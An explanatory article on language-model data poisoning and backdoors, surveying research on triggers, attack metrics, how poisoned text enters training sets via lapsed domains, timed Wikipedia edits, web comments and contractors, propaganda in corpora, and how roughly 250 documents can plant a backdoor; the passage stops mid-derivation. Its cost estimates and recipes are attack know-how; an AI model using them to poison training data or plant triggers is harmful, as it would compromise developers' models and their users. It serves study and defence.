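# Poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and leakage between security domains in language models

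## What poisoning, backdoors and security domains are

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as an attacker wants. Poisoning can produce a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the model's input meets a particular condition. Both matter for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because developers train them on more text than anyone could read, most of it written by strangers.

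Dependence on data creates a second problem, because a language model can reproduce parts of the text it learned from. If an organisation trains one model on the files of several departments, a person in one department may receive an answer drawn from another department's files. The model's owner therefore has to ask whether the training data can be trusted and whether they can control who gets that data out of the model.

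### How a language model takes in data

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

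Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same next-token method to a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with the better one marked by a person or another model. Developers either train a separate reward model on those judgements and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher on it, or adjust the language model's weights directly from the pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked, such as solving maths problems or writing computer commands, and strengthen whatever led to a correct attempt.

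The training stages use very different amounts of data. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 22.4 terabytes of uncompressed pretraining data, 939,000 fine-tuning samples, 378,000 preference samples and 29,900 reinforcement learning samples.

Outside data enters at every stage of training. In pretraining, it comes mainly from the web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both list more than ten trillion tokens of text, and their sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the company's own crawler. OpenAI also lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings, and Anthropic lists chats and coding sessions from people who send feedback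 or otherwise agree. Vendors and hired professionals write further examples for OpenAI. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so the outside data is mostly the tasks and the tests that score those answers.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how exposed the later stages are. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat post-training data as usually private and safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that developers often gather it from external contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, though they add that nobody has studied very well how practical this is. For some open models, the data is clearly not all private. According to the breakdown of Olmo 3's post-training data reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), about one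 in seven fine-tuning examples (302,406 of some 2.1 million) comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots.

### Poisoning with and without a trigger

The oldest poisoning attacks had no trigger. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST, the US standards institute (2025), describes one such attack on spam filters from 2008. The attackers filled spam with long runs of words that occur in legitimate mail, and filters that learned from those messages began to block legitimate mail too. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it degrades the whole model until nobody wants to use it. The damage usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, which limits how long such an attack can go unnoticed.

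A backdoor does not affect a model's general performance, so users see nothing unusual unless the input contains the trigger. The trigger activates the payload, which is whatever the attacker wanted the model to do, such as refuse to answer, write insecure code or run a command. NIST also describes a third kind of attack, targeted poisoning, which changes the model's output on a few inputs chosen in advance, without needing a trigger.

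Untriggered poisoning and backdoors overlap more in language models than in spam filters. Poisoning that makes a model disparage every product has no trigger, but a model that disparages only one company's products has, in effect, a backdoor triggered by a topic, even though the attacker never has to insert a special string into anyone's prompt.

Model poisoning and prompt injection are easy to confuse with data poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the weights directly, for instance by publishing a tampered model for others to download. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the trained model will read, such as a web page, without altering its training. A backdoor attacker may also use a web page to deliver a trigger, but the association between trigger and payload is already in the weights.

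### The backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a rule with two branches. Let x be the input, y the output, T the trigger, and p(y | x) the probability that the model produces y when given x. Then a backdoored model follows

> p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
>
> p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise

where p_base is the model's baseline behaviour and p_target the behaviour the attacker planted. The second is a distribution and need not be a single fixed sentence. One of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied makes the model repeat the same phrase whatever the rest of the prompt asks. Another makes it write insecure code, and there the output still depends on the request.

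In the formula, "contains T" suggests an exact match, but training does not guarantee one. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their models random fragments of the trigger, the fragments often activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a certain company's name as the trigger, and the backdoor also responded to paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. It is safer to think of the condition as a learned pattern with imprecise boundaries that the attacker only partly controls.

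That second experiment also weakens an older assumption about what an attacker needs. NIST described backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input at the time of use. This is true when the trigger is a rare string, because somebody has to put the string where the model will read it. But a file path can appear in the victim's own request, so an attacker who has planted the association in the training data does not need to control the input.

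Backdoor research began in 2017 with image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) described a weaker and more realistic attacker, who can add a few samples to the training data but has no access to the system trained on them.

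### Why ordinary testing misses it

A developer normally tests a model on held-out prompts and looks at the average score. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, every answer comes from the baseline branch of the rule, and the score measures only how the model behaves without the trigger. Passing such a test is part of the attacker's goal. In the attack Gu and colleagues defined, the user rejects any model whose accuracy on private validation data falls below a chosen threshold, so the backdoored model has to meet that threshold.

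Even a large test set is likely to miss a rare trigger. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one prompt out of a million. A test of 10,000 random prompts then has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, of including it at least once. Even if it did appear, testers would probably take a single strange answer among 10,000 for an ordinary mistake.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of poisoning on language models they trained from scratch as command-line agents, which carry out requests by issuing computer commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and kept all later training data clean. At four billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the unpoisoned model scored 58.3%. After post-training, the models with the more effective poison design got the first token of the right command in 67.2% of cases, compared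 with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model, and the exact command in 11.5%, compared with 11.9%. The unpoisoned model was a single training run, so gaps this small are weak evidence that poisoning helped or hurt. The poisoned agents never produced the attacker's command on the clean command test, but with the file-path trigger present, they produced it at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts.

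### Measuring a backdoor

Three metrics describe how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the payload does not appear. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs on which the payload does not appear when they contain a string that resembles the trigger, and Souly and colleagues use it to measure precision.

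Take an invented email assistant. Its trigger is the name of a certain project, and its payload is to leave deadlines out of summaries. A tester who knows the trigger runs three sets of emails, all of which mention a deadline:

| Emails | Number | Result | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the project name | 1,000 | Deadline missing in 870 | Attack success rate 87% |
| Without it | 1,000 | Deadline present in 998 | Clean accuracy 99.8% |
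| With a similar project name | 1,000 | Deadline present in 960 | Near-trigger accuracy 96% |

The attacker wants all three numbers to be high. If near-trigger accuracy were low, the backdoor would often go off by accident, and someone would eventually ask why deadlines were disappearing.

The 87% counts as evidence only when compared with the result of running the same 1,000 emails through an unpoisoned model. Emails about that project may be long and confusing, so that any model would miss the deadline in some of them. Hu and colleagues made an equivalent comparison, and their unpoisoned models did not issue the attacker's command on any prompt, with or without the trigger.

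Attack success rates also depend on what counts as a success. Hu and colleagues' headline figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. The choice is defensible, but it raises the rate considerably. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, about 97% of prompts (1 − 0.9^32) would count as successes. A rate measured this way is not comparable with a rate per attempt.

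"Clean accuracy" is also ambiguous. Souly and colleagues use it for the absence of the payload, as in the table. Other work, such as the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), uses it for ordinary task performance on clean inputs. A poor model that never shows the payload would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Some payloads can't be measured by counting. For a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is as ordinary language, and considered the attack successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. In that experiment, they found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough. This finding is why researchers distinguish the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training data, from the absolute number of poisoned samples.

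### Who can look inside

What an attacker can do and what a defender can find depends on their access to the model. Someone with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and its internal activity as it processes an input. Someone with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer does when using a model over the internet. NIST applies these terms to attackers and defines "white-box" more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. It uses "gray-box" for the range of cases in between.

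Defenders rarely have full knowledge of both a model and its training data. A company that downloads an open model can inspect every weight but may not know what text the model was trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their search for backdoors for defenders in this position. The developer has both the weights and the data, but the data runs to trillions of tokens, too many for people to read. A poisoner may need no access to the model. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's architecture or training recipe and can only place documents in the pretraining data.

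### Security domains and shared models

"Security domain" is a term from conventional computer security that helps describe who can get information out of a model after it has gone in. NIST's glossary lists six slightly different definitions. Some define a domain as whatever a single authority administers. Others define it by a shared policy, and the shortest of these is a "set of assets and resources subject to a common security policy". The Australian government also defines the term by policy, and specifies that the policy must cover the classification of the data, to whom the organisation may release it, and any special handling rules.

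For language models, the policy reading is more useful than the authority reading. A hospital has one administration, so its entire network could count as one domain under the authority reading, even though payroll staff should not read psychiatric notes. Under the policy reading, a security domain is a set of information and users that share one access rule, which may depend on classification level, department or customer.

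Conventional systems keep domains apart by checking, each time someone opens a file, whether that person may read it. This is harder with a shared model instance, meaning one trained model or one running copy of it that serves users from several domains. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a single assistant on all its case files, including those of two clients on opposite sides of a takeover. A lawyer acting for one client could then ask an innocent question about typical terms and get an answer containing a figure from the other client's file. This is cross-domain leakage, in which information from one domain reaches a user of another who is not entitled to it. It can happen without an attack and without anyone opening a forbidden file. Militaries plan to train models on classified data, and a similar leak from such a model could reveal a state secret.

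## How manipulated data gets into a training set

Most research on poisoning starts with an attacker who can already change the training data. In practice, the attacker first has to get text past the people and programs that collect, filter and buy that data, and some routes are much easier than others. Anyone can publish a web page, but a developer may never train on it. An attacker who works as a contractor writing fine-tuning examples has a better chance of getting text into the training set, but has to be hired first.

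### Expired domains and timed edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider with little money could put chosen content into image datasets that people really train on. Maintainers often publish these datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, because the images take up too much space or raise copyright problems, and each user downloads the images afresh. By then, some of the domains have lapsed, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from it under the original caption. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

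"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculates that $60 a year would buy enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and domains hosting 0.1% of its images had already lapsed and were on sale for under $1,000.

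To check that people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains per dataset and served only error messages from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the target image as they intended in 60% of cases.

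Wikipedia has a different weakness that matters more for language models. Its editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on each page when the copying program reached it. In 2022, that program went through the articles in a predictable order. From past edits and reversions, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed edits well could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The median for about 35 other languages was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves and expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

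Maintainers responded by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image for six datasets, including LAION-400M. A hash is a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes at all, and the most popular download tool now has an option to check it. However, the check also rejects images that have only been resized. Of the 2.9 million images from one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, so requiring a match would discard over 60% of them. Three newer datasets came out without hashes even after the preprint had described the attack. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include editors' reversions. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either fix.

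### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open pretraining corpus behind Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, where an attacker can't know which pages a developer will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who responds to this uncertainty by using software to post comments on a very large number of other people's websites. The attacker has no access to the developer's data or code, apart from filtering tools that anyone can download.

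Their estimate, which they call HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

> P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4%. To measure the other two without posting anything on live sites, they replaced existing comments in archived copies of the pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The software that turns a page into plain text, dropping menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

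Dolma 3's filters removed far more. Only 28.8% of the remaining pages passed the rule-based checks for things such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language check, and 47.1% of the pages left after that passed a quality classifier. The whole calculation is therefore

> P(page survives filtering) = 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055
>
> P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

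or about 0.13% per attempted page. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the factors multiply to 0.13%.) To get in the 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the attacker would have to attempt 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that well within reach of automated commenting.

The filters did little to single out poisoned pages. Pages with planted comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments, so most of the poisoned pages that failed would probably have failed anyway. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase the survival rate.

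The 190,000 figure is sensitive to the first factor, which counts every page with comments, even if strangers can't post there. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, 84,429 (23%) allowed posting without an account. If the same share holds for the 3.4%, an attacker without accounts has a 0.03% chance per page and needs around 820,000 attempts. Spam protection that runs on a site's own server doesn't show up in an archived page, and would raise the number further. But an attacker who tried only pages that accept comments, instead of choosing pages at random, would skip the first factor and need about 6,300 attempts, or 250 / (0.719 × 0.055). Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's, the only set that Graf and colleagues tested.

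They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than the Wikipedia share of Dolma 3, but this is true only for an attacker who tries every page in the crawl.

### Why advertisements failed and what rewriting removed

An attacker can buy advertisements that place text on thousands of sites at once, but Graf and colleagues found that this text almost never reaches a crawler. Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running the scripts in it, and ad networks use scripts to fetch the advertisement when a person opens the page. Among more than a million ad slots in the crawl, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad.

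A crawler that does run scripts is little better at capturing ad text. When Graf and colleagues re-scraped 10,000 pages with one, 75.9% of the ad slots loaded inside a frame from another site, which browsers isolate from the surrounding page for security. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it consisted of topic links generated by Google and stray bits of script, with nothing written by an advertiser.

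Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which also makes poisoning harder. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on several kinds of poison. Gibberish meant to follow a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. For poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time, but the trigger string, which the backdoor needs, survived only 6.7% of the time. Plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, because a paraphrase of an opinion still expresses the opinion.

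This result weakens the argument based on 250 documents, because rewriting almost entirely removes poison that consists of gibberish. A comment of about 40 words at the bottom of someone else's article is also a much weaker dose than a document written entirely as poison.

### What planted comments did to models

Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that contained statements favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data. They tested the models on held-out pairs of sentences that differed only in which brand they favoured, and recorded how often each model gave the higher probability to the sentence favouring the brand the attacker promoted. An unpoisoned model did so a little over half the time.

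The table shows the shift relative to an unpoisoned model of the same size when 0.1% of pretraining tokens were poisoned. The last column is the second shift divided by the first.

| Model size | Shift after pretraining (percentage points) | Shift after fine-tuning (percentage points) | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
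| 709M | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Pretraining on the poison shifted every model by about the same amount, but fine-tuning removed more of the effect from the larger ones. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining shift was 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001% and 2.6 points at 0.1%. These shifts are so small, and vary so little with the poisoning rate, that they could well be noise. When Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as ordinary sentences without question-and-answer labels, which would be the hardest version to filter out, the largest model showed no effect after fine-tuning (−0.3 points).

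These runs also used more poisoned data than the attack could easily deliver. The 1.3-billion-parameter model saw roughly 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 short comments. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting that many comments into the corpus would take around eight million attempts. Graf and colleagues therefore make a good case that comments can get into a corpus, but a much weaker case that those comments would change how a finished assistant answers. They did not test whether comments could plant a backdoor with a separate trigger.

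### Contractors and users

Post-training sets are much smaller than pre-training sets, so each poisoned example has more influence. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) judged tampering with post-training data more potent than poisoning the web, but arguably less practical because developers often check this data by hand. Press reports about the companies that supply the data make these checks seem less dependable.

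AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for Outlier, an AI-training work platform owned by the data supplier Scale AI. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to Outlier accounts, and cited internal documents showing that Scale AI had fought fraudulent accounts for years. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to a Scale AI programme for training Google's models flooded it with gibberish, wrong information and GPT-generated text, according to internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained and Futurism summarised. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, reported that Scale AI had left project documents for three developers open to anyone with the link, and that some were editable.

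The people in these reports seem to have wanted wages, and none of the reports links them to a backdoor or establishes how much of their bad work reached a trained model. But a saboteur would also need an account, possibly in someone else's name, and submissions that pass review. Passing review might even be easier for a saboteur who takes the time to do the job well, because an insecure line in otherwise excellent code is harder to spot than gibberish.

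Human feedback gives an attacker less freedom, because a labeller who compares two answers can only mark one as better and can't add new text to the training data. To plant a backdoor this way, the labeller would have to prefer the bad answer whenever the trigger appeared, often enough for the model to learn the pattern despite the other labellers' judgements. Writing the prompts as well would help, since a rare trigger may otherwise never appear.

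Ordinary users can sometimes supply training text. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early warning. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that the company shut Tay down in 2016, after 16 hours online, because trolls had got it to post offensive messages. Developers now typically collect conversations and select from them later, so users can't know whether a given chat will be used. Some open models use such text heavily, including Olmo 3, whose fine-tuning data contains WildChat conversations.

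### Generated data and downloaded models

When one model generates the training data for another, an outsider cannot submit data directly. An attacker must instead poison the generating model or plant something in its source material that survives rewriting. In Graf and colleagues' test, brand claims survived rewriting fairly well, but trigger strings did not. Poor contractor work can also introduce generated text, as it did in the Google programme, and the developer may then not know which model generated it.

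An attacker can train a backdoored model and upload it to a public repository instead of tampering with someone else's training data. The attacker then controls the whole training process and can test the backdoor before release. They still have to get people to choose the model over thousands of others, which probably takes a trusted name or impressive benchmark scores. A company that downloads the model can't inspect the poisoned documents, because the attacker never has to publish them. If the company then uses the model to generate training data, the attacker may also compromise a model trained on that data.

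### Planted content outside the laboratory

Nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoor in a deployed commercial model that came from poisoned web pages, but a backdoor with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for a long time. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to attack two image datasets. The one suspicious domain they found in the smaller dataset belonged to a speculator serving advertisements, and they found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M.

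The documented cases mostly involve propaganda, and the best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material in enormous quantities. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, researchers at the American Sunlight Project called the practice "LLM grooming", though they described the motive only as potential. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

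A page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in a model. DFRLab tested this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of an article and checking whether it continued word for word. It could not properly test the Pravda pages because most of them are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023. The model reproduced almost verbatim a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, were empty in the archive because scripts load their text, as with advertisements. Press releases on those sites did not depend on scripts, and the model reproduced one of them nearly word for word.

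DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". There is strong evidence that the text of the RT article and the press release reached training. But RT writes for human readers and other sites copy its articles, so the article may have been collected without anyone planting it for models. A model that recites an article when given its first sentence also may not repeat the article's claims when someone asks an ordinary question.

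The strongest evidence that published propaganda changes a model's answers concerns Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, to state-coordinated news. These documents make up 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese-language documents. Commercial models given the first half of distinctive phrases from that news completed them as expected 3–10% of the time. In a controlled experiment, Llama 2 13B was trained further on as few as 6,400 such documents. When prompted in Chinese, it then gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons. The study does not show that anyone wrote the articles for crawlers, and it involves no hidden trigger. Exposure is probably worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*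 finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web data in the corpus it examined.

Many cases that the press describes as poisoned training data actually involve live web search, in which a chatbot looks up pages while answering and the model's weights stay the same. For example, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covers a report by the monitoring company NewsGuard, which found that chatbots repeated Pravda narratives in 33% of answers. Despite its headline, the article quotes a NewsGuard passage about "retrieved data".

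A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less support for false claims. It put 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots repeatedly. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The audit also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of questions and for including answers that flagged a claim as disinformation in its count. It attributes the problem more to gaps in reliable coverage than to deliberate manipulation, although a propagandist could fill such a gap on purpose.

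Other live-search cases look more deliberate. According to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, a Latvian report on a study by the think tank Demos, 16.6% of answers from five companies' models used articles from a sanctioned Russian outlet in ways that could serve its propaganda. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that anti-AI activists got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Some sites appear to have no audience other than AI systems. Delo's *Zavajajoče besede robotskih sogovornikov* describes about 150 articles on Israel and the Palestinians from an invented "Hanover Institute", which US government filings trace to a contractor for an advertising agency. It is unclear whether any model was trained on these articles.

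A developer can block a propaganda site from live search as soon as someone identifies it, but blocking the site doesn't remove what a model has already learned from its pages.

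## How training links a trigger to a behaviour, and how much poison it takes

Graf and colleagues' estimate of 190,000 web pages started from a target of 250 poisoned documents. For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly seems to rise with the size of the training set, even though more clean text dilutes the poison. The way training works partly explains why.

### How a rare association forms

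Training proceeds in steps, each of which uses one batch of text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −log p, and the step adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss of the batch. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each possible token, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is

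> slope = p − 1

If the model already gave the token a probability of 0.99, the slope is −0.01 and the token changes the weights very little. If the probability was one in a million, the slope is almost −1, the steepest it can be. Before poisoning, the payload is a very improbable continuation of the trigger, so the first poisoned documents produce slopes close to −1.

A rare trigger is also easier to link to a behaviour because the same kind of payload follows it every time, so the adjustments made in training mostly point the same way. A common word has thousands of different continuations in ordinary text, and the adjustments they cause partly cancel out.

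The rest of the model's behaviour survives because clean text makes up nearly all of what training optimises. If ε is the poisoning rate, then

> total loss = (1 − ε) × loss on clean text + ε × loss on poisoned text

The model with the lowest total training loss produces the payload after the trigger and nowhere else, and a large network has enough capacity to learn that exception. A model that produced the payload everywhere would have a very high loss on clean text, while one that never produced it would have a high loss only on the poisoned text. When ε, the poisoned fraction of the data, is smaller, learning the exception reduces the total loss by less, but the same model still has the lowest total.

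Clean text without the trigger does little to remove a backdoor, because it never shows the trigger followed by something ordinary. It can weaken the backdoor only indirectly, by changing weights that the backdoor shares with other behaviour. Souly and colleagues measured this in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions. They trained it on five batches of poison near the end of its 143,000-batch schedule, then on clean text for the rest. The attack success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took much longer than the one before. The model at first also reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger, but a short stretch of clean training corrected this, which helps an attacker by making the backdoor more precise.

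Longer training on clean data can weaken a backdoor further. When Souly and colleagues put poisoned data at the start of a fine-tuning run and followed it with 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate dropped to nearly zero.

### 250 documents in 72 models

In earlier pretraining experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, typically 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500 and scattered them at random through the training data.

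The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal because earlier research had found that it makes good use of a given computing budget. To vary the amount of data separately from model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of size and data with three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

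Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it in a freshly pretrained model. Testing whether a trigger stops a model from refusing harmful requests requires a model that has already learned to refuse them.

They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

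> perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ))

A perplexity of 50 means the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. With 250 or 500 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every configuration, far above the 50 that counted as success. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents.

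The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

> 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

As a share of the training data, this amount shrinks quickly as the models grow:

| Model size | Training tokens at 20 per parameter | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

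The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the backdoor worked about equally well in both. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training in all the models, after a similar number of poisoned documents. This pattern was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

The result could still come from two effects that cancel out. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which would make them easier to poison, but their larger training sets dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their runs with half and double the data hold model size fixed, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and models of up to 2 billion parameters. Whether the effects cancel makes no difference to an attacker targeting a large Chinchilla-optimal model. It would matter for a small model trained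 on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because the extra data would dilute the poison without any increase in model size to offset it.

### Poison that arrives all at once

Gibberish is an easy payload to teach, because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues therefore trained Pythia-6.9B on a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They resumed training from published intermediate checkpoints so they could choose exactly which batches contained poison.

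Souly and colleagues took a version of Pythia from halfway through its training and trained it for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on also made little difference. The researchers took versions of Pythia from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on entirely poisoned batches, with the same learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment). All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches.

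The density of poisoned samples within a batch did matter. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the samples in each poisoned batch and found that at higher densities it took more poisoned samples in total to get the same effect. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 samples, so 1,024 poisoned samples are spread over two steps at 50% density but ten steps at 10%, and each step can build on the one before.

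The hypothesis would explain why four fully poisoned batches (4,096 samples) were needed when 250 documents were enough for the gibberish payload. But the payloads differ, and Souly and colleagues leave the question for further research. The penalty for packing poison densely into batches would rarely affect someone poisoning the web. With batches the size of Pythia's (about 2.1 million tokens), pretraining on 260 billion tokens takes about 124,000 steps. If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly across those steps, nearly every one falls in a different step.

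### Fine-tuning and the training recipe

Post-training is a harder test of the count of poisoned examples, because the datasets are so small that a few dozen examples can be a large share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For every poisoned example, they added a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless instructions.

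Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The same held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, although that model needed more of them. They also taught it to answer in German after the trigger. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples make up 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

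"Near-constant" does allow for some growth. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

> ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β gives

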